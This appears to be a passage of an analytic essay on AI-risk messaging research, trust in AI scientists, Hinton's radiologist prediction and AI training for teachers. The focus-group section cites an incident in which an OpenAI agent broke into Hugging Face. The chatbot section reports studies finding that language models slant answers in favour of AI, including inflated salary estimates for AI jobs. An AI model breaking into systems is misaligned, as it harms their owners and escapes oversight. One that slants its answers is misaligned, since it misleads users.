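In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff listed AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93% listed inflation. A legislator whose staff believe this has little reason to defy a technology company over AI, even if polls show that voters support regulation.

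### Eighteen messages, best and worst

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out which messages about AI move people to act. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20–21, 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

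They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the best and the worst, and did this 15 times. Each message therefore appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543 times

The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score 600 / 3,543, or about +0.17. Analysts can also fit a model that gives each message a strength *u* and assumes that, among four messages, people pick message *i* as best with probability

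*e*^(*u*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*u*₁) + *e*^(*u*₂) + *e*^(*u*₃) + *e*^(*u*₄))

Under this model, if one message's strength is 0.7 higher than another's, people pick it about twice as often as the weaker one, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. The two methods usually rank messages in similar order. Forcing people to choose also keeps them from calling everything important, as respondents often do on rating scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores also varied least among the messages about children, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The description of it as "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics", in the paper's abstract and in the Centre for Future Generations' web summary, *From catastrophic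 to concrete*, is therefore an overstatement.

Each message was shown over 3,500 times, so chance is a minor worry. A bigger worry is that each theme was tested with only three messages. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse.

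The scores also don't show whether any message works. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average zero across the 18 messages however good or bad the messages are. Suppose a jobs message would get 40% of people in one country to sign a petition and an extinction message would get 38%, while in another country the figures would be 4% and 1%. If people preferred the jobs message equally often in both countries, the scores would be identical. Researchers could have distinguished the two cases by including a control group and offering everyone a real petition at the end.

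Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly, especially when the behaviour would make them look public-spirited. And an average preference is a questionable guide for a movement, which depends on a small number of very committed people. If 11 of the 1,063 respondents, about 1%, would have given up their evenings after reading about extinction, their answers would hardly have affected the scores, even though 1% of American adults is more than two million people.

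Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules that reduce AI's risks. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The researchers say "early warnings of mortal danger" moved them to act, so the result goes against what persuaded them personally. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a June 2025 survey, and the paper presents the message test as a way to "validate" that strategy.

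### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for their result but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One possible explanation for the weaker response to existential risk is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own mortality defend themselves by holding on to their existing worldview and dismissing the message. Many experiments have tested the theory, but it doesn't fit the ranking of the themes very well. Weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death, and that theme did better than existential risk. Death also came up in focus groups on the children theme, where participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. Research on fear appeals also found no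 general tendency for frightening messages to backfire. The paper suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but a person who extends the first six months in a straight line expects it to grow elevenfold. Psychologists have repeatedly found this mistake, even among educated people who know about it. It may well be why scenarios of runaway progress feel unrealistic. But many Americans already say they believe AI will escape human control, and a bias that explains disbelief can't explain why they do nothing.

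The self-reference effect fits better. People remember information more easily when they can connect it to themselves, and most people have had a job and everyone has been a child, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But research on the effect is mostly about memory, not political action. The oldest respondents reacted most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though many of them must have been retired, and non-parents ranked the message about children second. Concern for grandchildren may explain some of this, but then "self-reference" would mean little more than caring about something.

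The researchers also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They explain its effect by saying that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a catastrophe can become a good campaign theme once people have seen a smaller version of it.

A simpler explanation is that respondents may have thought a petition could do something about chatbots for children but not about superintelligence. The test can't separate this explanation from the other three. There was a sign of this in the focus groups, where people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics because they felt retraining was their own responsibility. People may therefore also care about the theme that won the message test without acting on it.

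Worry about jobs was growing anyway. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Messages on jobs may have scored well because they repeated what people already thought. Repeating a common view helps attract attention but leaves less room to change minds.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concerns about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They also concede that the effort could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Their data can't show which outcome is more likely, since they didn't ask whether people who chose the messages about children would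 support such tests or audits.

### From current dangers to future ones

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the opinion research firm Engagious recommends that campaigners go through several themes in order. It ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like.

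The script that worked began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to emerging problems, using the example of the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. It ended with specific remedies, including government testing, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres.

In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the part about catastrophe. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. This partly explains why the focus groups' results differed from those of the MaxDiff test, which took place in October 2025, nine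 months before the incident, when there was no comparable event to support an extinction message.

The comparison between the rounds is weak, though, because Engagious also made other changes. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious doesn't describe testing a version that started with extinction, so the groups show that people accepted this order but not that it works better than another. It reports neither the number of participants nor a client, which matters because its stated "most important takeaway" is that there is a compelling case for safety rules.

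In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaigner who only wants agreement with those rules could leave out extinction. A campaigner who also wants people to understand the reason for the rules would have to mention it. Conservatives liked specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

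Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, but participants didn't believe its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is one of the few tests of an industry-style message, but a fair test would use a script that the industry considered its best. The hopeful news article that Palm and colleagues tested did raise expectations of AI, so modest claims may be more persuasive than grand ones.

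### What people choose instead of a ban

The AI Policy Institute, an American group, describes its polling as independent research and also uses it to press for regulation. In its press release *New Polling* (2026), it said voters "want lawmakers to act". For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 and offered them three pairs of policies on data centres in their own community.

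| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, or allow with no AI rules | 57% ban, 21% allow | 22% |
| Ban, or allow with safeguards | 38% ban, 47% allow | 15% |
| Allow with no AI rules, or with safeguards | 6% no rules, 73% safeguards | 20% |

*Source: AI Policy Institute.*

Support for the same ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, so about a third of that support depended on the alternative. A poll showing that most people want a ban is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the alternative was. Depending on the alternative, a poll can find a majority for or against a policy without anyone changing their mind about AI.

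The report overstates support when it says that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, "accept" a local data centre with safeguards. Those figures come from a choice between two options that did not include a ban, so people who wanted no data centre could only avoid choosing one by answering "not sure". When a ban was an option, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the data centre with safeguards.

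We also can't tell which safeguard mattered. The option, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs. It didn't mention electricity bills or water. In the same survey, a pro-industry option, in which the government would avoid new review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly, lost 19% to 69%. But the opposing option listed dangers including bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the pro-industry option didn't mention any diseases AI might cure.

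Data centres are still the clearest case of a worry about AI becoming more intense. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed the same. Living near a data centre can't be the main reason, because only a small fraction of opponents do, according to polling cited in Morrone's *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The polling was done by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies. A data centre may be easier to fight than a language model because it has a fixed location and usually needs a permit.

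### A message that pushes extinction into the background

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, wants people to see AI as a matter of social justice and to support rules that protect marginalised communities. It advises speakers to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to say that it isn't conscious, and to explain that it "echoes" the biases of society. An example is software that sends more police to neighbourhoods with many past arrests, when those arrests may have happened because the police were already there.

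In FrameWorks' focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success, because people can concentrate on what they can control when existential fears are "pushed to the background". But for someone who thinks extinction is a real danger, that reassurance is a reason not to use the message, since a system needn't be conscious to do damage.

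The FrameWorks Institute has stronger evidence than the other groups in one respect, because it tested its messages in controlled survey experiments on 7,867 adults. But it says the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, when most people had little or no experience of chatbots. It also says that focus groups in August 2023 helped refine the messages for these surveys, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. The surveys measured whether people understood bias in AI and supported policies against it, not whether they acted on it.

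### Signatures and donations

None of these four studies measured real signatures, letters or donations. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group. The petitions covered subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. So a threat as deadly and remote as nuclear war doesn't necessarily stop people from acting, though a tailored conversation is much more powerful than a one-line message, and signing a petition online takes only a moment.

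*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured charitable giving. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to stress what a donation would achieve, competed with professional canvassers, and the share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. That is consistent with the finding that fear appeals work better when they explain that the remedy works, but because the experiment compared persuaders, it can't show that this argument was better than any other. According to the paper, a message's effect on attitudes can also be uncorrelated with its effect on behaviour. If that holds for AI risk, the theme that scores best in a survey might not get the most signatures.

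A campaign with a large mailing list could find out. It would send randomly chosen groups different messages with the same petition attached, and count who signs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups when a share *p* signs on average, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people. If 5% sign after one message and 7% after another, that is about 2,260 per group, or nearly 16,000 for all six themes and a control group. The campaign could write to everyone again a few months later with a petition about catastrophic risk. If the people it had first approached about children signed this one more often than the control group did, Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy would have its first direct support.

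## Whom people believe about AI

Most experiments on AI messages vary the content and either keep the speaker the same or don't mention one. Outside an experiment, people usually have some idea of who is talking, and may believe a professor but not a chief executive who uses the same words.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel of US adults to compare views of AI science with views of climate science and of science in general. They asked 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, then asked about AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people). Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, covering whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects its own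 mistakes and benefits people. The table shows some of the average ratings, scored so that higher numbers are always more favourable.

| | Climate science, 2023 | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Benefit me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

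*Source: Walter and colleagues.*

AI science had the lowest overall rating of the three, which Walter and colleagues attribute mainly to fear of unintended consequences. That item did get AI's lowest score, but science in general also scores badly on it. In 2025, AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on unintended consequences, 0.59 on trustworthiness and 0.26 on competence. Americans seem fairly sure that AI scientists are competent but much less sure that they are trustworthy. A speaker who responds to distrust by listing qualifications is therefore addressing the smallest of those three gaps.

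Ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. A phrase like "AI scientists" covers both professors and OpenAI employees, so some respondents may have pictured the chief executives they see on the news.

### Politics

People's views of AI scientists had little to do with their politics. In 2025 liberals rated science in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI science only 0.28 points higher, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap for climate science had been 1.32 points. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate science, 17% for science in general and 2% for AI. Someone who talks about AI can therefore still expect both liberals and conservatives to listen, which a climate scientist often can't.

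This may no longer have been true in 2026. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found Democrats and Republicans almost equally likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society (49% and 47%). But 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans and 39% of independents. Walter and colleagues had found no link between ideology and support for such funding after accounting for people's views of AI scientists. By early spring 2026, Annenberg's survey found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

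*In AI We Trust* (2025), based on another national survey, found that the link between trusting those who manage AI and supporting AI differed between liberals and conservatives. It concluded that Americans were beginning to view AI "through a political lens". The surveys used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. The parties seem to agree about how risky AI is and to disagree more about what the government should do, so I think it would be too strong to say that AI has become partisan.

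### Explaining a motive

If people doubt AI scientists' values more than their competence, explaining those values might help. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), by Janet Yang and colleagues, tested this with 694 American adults. Each read a first-person story by a medical scientist who was developing AI to identify rare diseases and had used it to help a sick child. One version stressed the scientist's achievements, another the wish to help people, and a third no particular value.

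According to SciCommBites' *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, the achievement version raised only the scientist's perceived competence, while the altruistic version also raised perceived benevolence, integrity and general trustworthiness.

The evidence that the stories changed anyone's view of AI is weaker. Readers who thought the scientist was benevolent tended to identify with the scientist. Those who identified more also expected more benefit from AI diagnosis, and those who expected more benefit were more willing to discuss it with others. But the researchers assigned only the story at random, and readers who already liked medical AI may have found it easier to identify with someone who builds it. The altruistic version did not affect how much conservatives identified with the scientist. Most participants were white, female and liberal, so the average result may not hold for the country as a whole.

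Yang and colleagues advise scientists to share altruistic motives "rather than their credentials or ambitions". The experiment is better evidence for sharing altruistic motives than for leaving out credentials or ambitions, because none of the three versions combined altruism with credentials. Anyone can also claim to want to help sick children, whatever their real motives. *When Stories Are Not Enough* (2026), a commentary, argues that a story can attract attention without making the science credible.

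### Saying that experts agree

A speaker can also cite many experts instead of one. According to the gateway belief model, when people hear that scientists agree, they first raise their estimate of how many do, then adjust their own beliefs, and then become more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to AI. The messages raised people's estimates of how many scientists agreed. Higher estimates went with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn went with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and hope mattered more among people who thought they can.

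An indirect effect of this kind can be real and still very small. If each step passes on only part of the change, then

effect on support = *a* × *b* × *c*

where *a* is the rise in perceived agreement, *b* is how much beliefs change for each unit of that rise, and *c* is how much support changes for each unit of belief. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.4, all in standard deviations, support rises by 0.06. On the seven-point scale of the Wisconsin survey, that is about a tenth of a point.

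Research on climate change suggests that these invented numbers are not too pessimistic. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave consensus messages to part of a sample of 10,527 people. The standard message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but it shifted their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and did not directly increase support for public action. The messages worked better on people who had heard them less often, so similar messages about AI could have a larger effect because the argument is newer.

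It is harder to find something that AI experts agree on. The AI Impacts survey showed that they disagree about extinction, and whether they agree about AI's benefits depends on who counts as an expert. Pew found that 56% of its experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of its long-term impact, against 10% of the public. Pew's experts were mostly positive about medical care and the economy, whereas the newer survey found no field in which most practitioners expected an overall benefit. A speaker could choose whichever survey suited the message, so it is safer to cite agreement on a narrower point, such as the worry about too little regulation that most of Pew's experts shared with the public.

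Hearing that experts agree may also affect what people think of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 people, starts from the idea that a consensus message tells people something about climate scientists as well as about the climate. For AI, such a message could backfire, because someone who thinks AI scientists don't share their values might take unanimity as a sign that those scientists are a closed group.

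### Why the name on the message may not matter much

Yang and colleagues changed what the speaker revealed about their motives, and the clearest effect was on trust in that speaker. Brodeur and colleagues measured views of AI, and found that crediting a paragraph to a scientist or to a news outlet made almost no difference. The results seem to conflict, but the two experiments changed and measured different things. A scientist and a news outlet are also both fairly respectable sources. A university hospital and the company that sells the software would make a sharper comparison.

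The effect of a label would be hard to detect even if it existed. Suppose readers move 36% of the way towards a message from a source they trust and 30% of the way towards one from a source they trust less. The hopeful paragraph was about 61 points from what people already believed, so the two sources would produce results that differ by

(0.36 − 0.30) × 61 ≈ 3.7 points

on a scale of 200. The same experiment could not reliably distinguish a 4.2-point change in support for regulation from zero. Its result therefore shows that the choice between these two sources is unlikely to matter much, but not that people ignore who is speaking.

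### Speakers with something to sell

Americans trust scientists in general much more than they trust AI companies. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Pew's finding that 76% of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, though Republicans are 22 points less likely than Democrats to say so. In a survey that Pew published in 2025, about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. A government official who says an AI system is safe may therefore be no more convincing than the company that made it.

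Trust in scientists doesn't carry over to every subject. A patient may reasonably believe a doctor about the errors of a program that reads scans, and a teacher may believe a colleague who has used a chatbot in class for a year, but neither the doctor nor the colleague has any special authority on superintelligence.

*Ingredients of a confusing cocktail* (2026) found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use or knowledge did, and that people who trusted AI corporations and science more were more positive about AI. Trust may improve people's opinions of AI, but liking AI could also lead them to trust the companies, because people who like a product tend to think well of its maker.

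Disclosing a financial interest helps the listener more than the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks a product has an even chance of being useful. An independent tester would praise a useful product 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, so the tester's praise should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. A salesperson would praise every useful product and 90% of useless ones, so the same praise should raise the estimate only to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%. A listener who mistakes the salesperson for a tester will be too confident by 27 percentage points.

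People may not discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Guessing the value of coins is very different from judging AI policy, but the experiment is a reason to want independent tests of a product as well as disclosure by its seller.

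A chief executive who calls their own company's technology dangerous seems to be speaking against their own interest, which should make the warning more believable. If warnings help to sell AI, as people who call them advertising argue, that advantage disappears. People need to rely less on a speaker's honesty when they can check an incident for themselves, which may be partly why the Hugging Face break-in worked better than executives' warnings in Engagious's focus groups.

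### Chatbots on the subject of AI

People can now ask an AI about AI. In *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*, Dolan (2026) reported on the news site PsyPost that language models are more positive than people about artificial general intelligence. In the study behind the story, *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) put 39 questions around New Year 2024 to seven models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bard, Llama-2-70B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and PPLX-70B-Chat. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged 3.77, ranging from 3.32 for Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4, while the 337 people in the study averaged 2.97.

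Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average score was 49 for people and 69 for the models. Bojić and colleagues also express the human average as 59.4%, which makes people look mildly favourable. They calculated that percentage by dividing the average by five, but the original scale starts at 1, so even the most hostile answers possible would score 20%.

The human samples are a weak basis for comparison, because two came from university networks in Serbia and the third from an international community of futurists. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) offers a rough check. Its British respondents averaged 56.7 on a scale from 0 (AI will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm), which is also below the models' score, though the question was different. A single score also hides mixed feelings. In the British survey, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots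 and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both.

In the study Bojić describes in Springer Nature Communities' *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, the published scores don't show that commercial models are more favourable to AI than open-source ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard averaged 3.74, while the openly available Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models averaged 3.86. Bojić recalls a student noticing that the commercial models seemed more favourable. That impression could lead people to suspect companies of training their models to promote AI, but Bojić says the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

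All seven models are long out of date, but newer ones show a related tendency. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, by asking for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when it did. That doesn't prove bias, because AI may be a good recommendation, and asking for the "most promising" options invites it.

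The salary test is more convincing. Trabelsi and colleagues took 495 pairs of similar real jobs, one in AI and one not, and had the models estimate salaries. Giving a job the AI title and leaving all its other details unchanged raised the estimate by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more, so the models exaggerated the advantage by

1.102 / 1.027 − 1 ≈ 7.3%

In a larger sample, all 11 models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for comparable jobs. So a student who asks a chatbot about careers may get an optimistic message about AI without asking for an opinion on it.

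Neither study measured whether users come to share the chatbot's optimism. The petition experiment showed that chatbots can persuade people when researchers instruct them to, but a slight slant in ordinary answers could have a much smaller effect. That slant would also be harder to notice than a salesperson's. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the bias from training text that associates AI with growth and innovation. If so, the company may have no hidden motive to disclose.

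## Talking to doctors and teachers

Doctors and teachers hear the same warnings and promises about AI as everyone else, but they also have to decide whether to use it with patients and students. That makes them a good test of the claim that talking about specific uses helps people more than sweeping predictions do. Scientists and companies have made such predictions about both professions, and doctors and teachers have since said in surveys and interviews what they want to know.

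### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than these doctors, who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to Quartz, he then added, "It might be 10 years, but we got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Yoshua Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected. The argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning had become famous for recognising what was in pictures, and radiologists spend much of the day looking at scans.

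Radiologists are still in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and that the American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. The Mayo figures come from one famous hospital and the supply figure is a forecast, but pay also suggests strong demand. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which hospitals would be unlikely to pay if software had taken over the work.

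In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". For example, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic had already helped develop a tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

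Even software that read every scan perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, carry out some procedures and answer for mistakes. Suppose reading images takes up a share *s* of their time, software takes over all of it, and hospitals then scan *v* times as many patients. The number of radiologists they need changes by a factor of

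(1 − *s*) × *v*

If AI cuts the time radiologists spend reading each scan by 60% and the number of scans stays the same, hospitals need 60% fewer radiologists. If quicker reading leads hospitals to scan two and a half times as many patients, they need as many radiologists as before. Deciding how many to train therefore takes a forecast of how many scans doctors will order, as well as one about reading images, and Hinton's remark didn't include a forecast of scan orders.

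Hinton's "Stop training radiologists" was advice about a job, not just a claim about a task, and people repeated it accurately. Gans separates the remark into a prediction and a prescription, and Hinton's later explanation justifies part of the prediction but none of the prescription. His remark would have been less memorable but more useful to hospitals if he had said that software would soon match radiologists at finding certain abnormalities in certain scans, so hospitals should test it and trainees should learn to check it.

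Some students seem to have taken the predictions seriously. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI would keep them from considering it. We can't tell how much of that anxiety came from Hinton, and students may not do what they say in a survey. The New Republic published an article by a young doctor who was in college when Hinton made the remark and went into radiology anyway.

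Hospitals would have done themselves lasting damage if they had followed the advice to stop training radiologists. Training a radiologist in the US takes about five years after medical school, so a hospital that took its last trainees in 2016 would have had no new radiologists after 2021. Quartz describes a worldwide shortage of radiologists during the covid pandemic.

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines runs out in 2026. AI has improved greatly since he set it, and a student who starts training now may work into the 2060s, so one failed forecast is weak evidence about that student's prospects. For now, nearly half of physicians strongly oppose letting patients use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a doctor involved, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but they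 also see what happens when patients misread results.

Hinton's mistake also affects how people hear his warnings about extinction. It is a fair reason to be sceptical when he gives a date or calls something obvious. But it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of a system more capable than they are, because the argument for that risk doesn't depend on how hospitals divide up their work.

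### What doctors ask for

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2. It found that 81% used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3, according to Fierce Healthcare. If those averages include physicians who don't use AI, the average user had about 2.9 uses in 2023 and 2.8 in 2026, so the rise seems to come from more doctors using AI rather than from each user doing more with it.

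Doctors most often use AI to summarise medical research and write up patients' care, not to read scans, the task Hinton had in mind. Their hopes for it are similarly practical. Seven in ten are optimistic that AI will lighten their administrative work, and 76% see an advantage for patient care, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds*.

The same article reports that 92% of doctors want more training, 86% stress privacy, and 85% want a say in decisions to adopt AI. Fierce Healthcare lists rules on liability among doctors' top priorities. A doctor who relies on a faulty summary wants to know who will be responsible if a patient is harmed. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports that 88% are concerned about losing their skills. In an earlier experiment, a story about wanting to help a sick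 child made readers trust a medical scientist, but a similar story from a developer would not meet any of these requests.

The percentages call for some caution, because few professionals would report in a survey that they want less training or no say in how they work. The three requests also all scored between 85% and 92%, so the survey can't show which matters most to doctors. A test that made doctors choose among the requests, like the one campaigners used to compare messages about jobs and extinction, would be more informative.

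The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence", which suggests software assisting a doctor and so presupposes an answer to the question Hinton raised. Doctors may respond more favourably to a questionnaire that uses this term than to one that uses "artificial intelligence", though we can't tell from the survey by how much.

### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York to train teachers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million for it over five years, according to Klein (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*. The academy offers free workshops and online courses, and the union hopes to reach 400,000 educators in that time, about a tenth of the country's teachers, according to its *AFT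 to Launch National Academy for AI Instruction*. If the pledge were the whole budget, it would come to $57.50 per educator, which might pay for a workshop but hardly for a year of regular support.

*Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026), an article in the newspaper Education Week, describes a session on March 18, 2026, attended by about 50 teachers. They learned to build agents, AI tools that carry out tasks with several steps. A science teacher wanted one that would search his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. A preschool assistant wanted help finding another approach quickly when a lesson or a plan for a struggling child wasn't working.

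The academy has teachers train other teachers, with limited support from the companies. Some participants shaped the material themselves. They built agents that write letters to parents about field trips, discipline or a child's difficulties in class. The teachers had the agents tailor each letter to the student, follow district and union guidelines, and suggest next steps based on research. Teachers are much better placed than a software company to make these decisions.

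Some experts told Sparks that teachers who hand such letters over to AI may remember less about their students, a drawback that someone promoting the example might leave out. The ten minutes a teacher spends thinking about a child while writing to a parent may matter more than the letter.

Sparks gave neither a running total of attendance nor any evaluation of the training. The 50 people at that session were one eight-thousandth of the academy's target, but even a full head count would be weak evidence of whether the training helps. If a course had more applicants than places, the academy could admit people by lottery and later compare the teaching of those admitted with that of the other applicants. Anthropic plans a study in Detroit of how its product Claude for Teachers affects teachers' work and well-being, according to EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers*. That study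 would test the product, not the academy's courses, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

### The dispute over company money

Critics ask why a union would let AI companies pay for lessons about AI. According to Fortune, the companies get a way into schools and a chance to win over students. *An Uncomfortable Union*, by Cherkin and Champney, makes a broader objection that would apply whoever funded the academy. It argues that there is no ethical way to use AI, because companies build it on plagiarised work and only a few of them benefit.

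Others object to the secrecy. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a campus labour blog, says that neither the union nor Microsoft announced the summits that Microsoft was supposed to host for labour leaders in the winter of 2023–24, or revealed who paid the leaders' expenses. The union could answer this complaint more easily, by publishing the contracts and the accounts.

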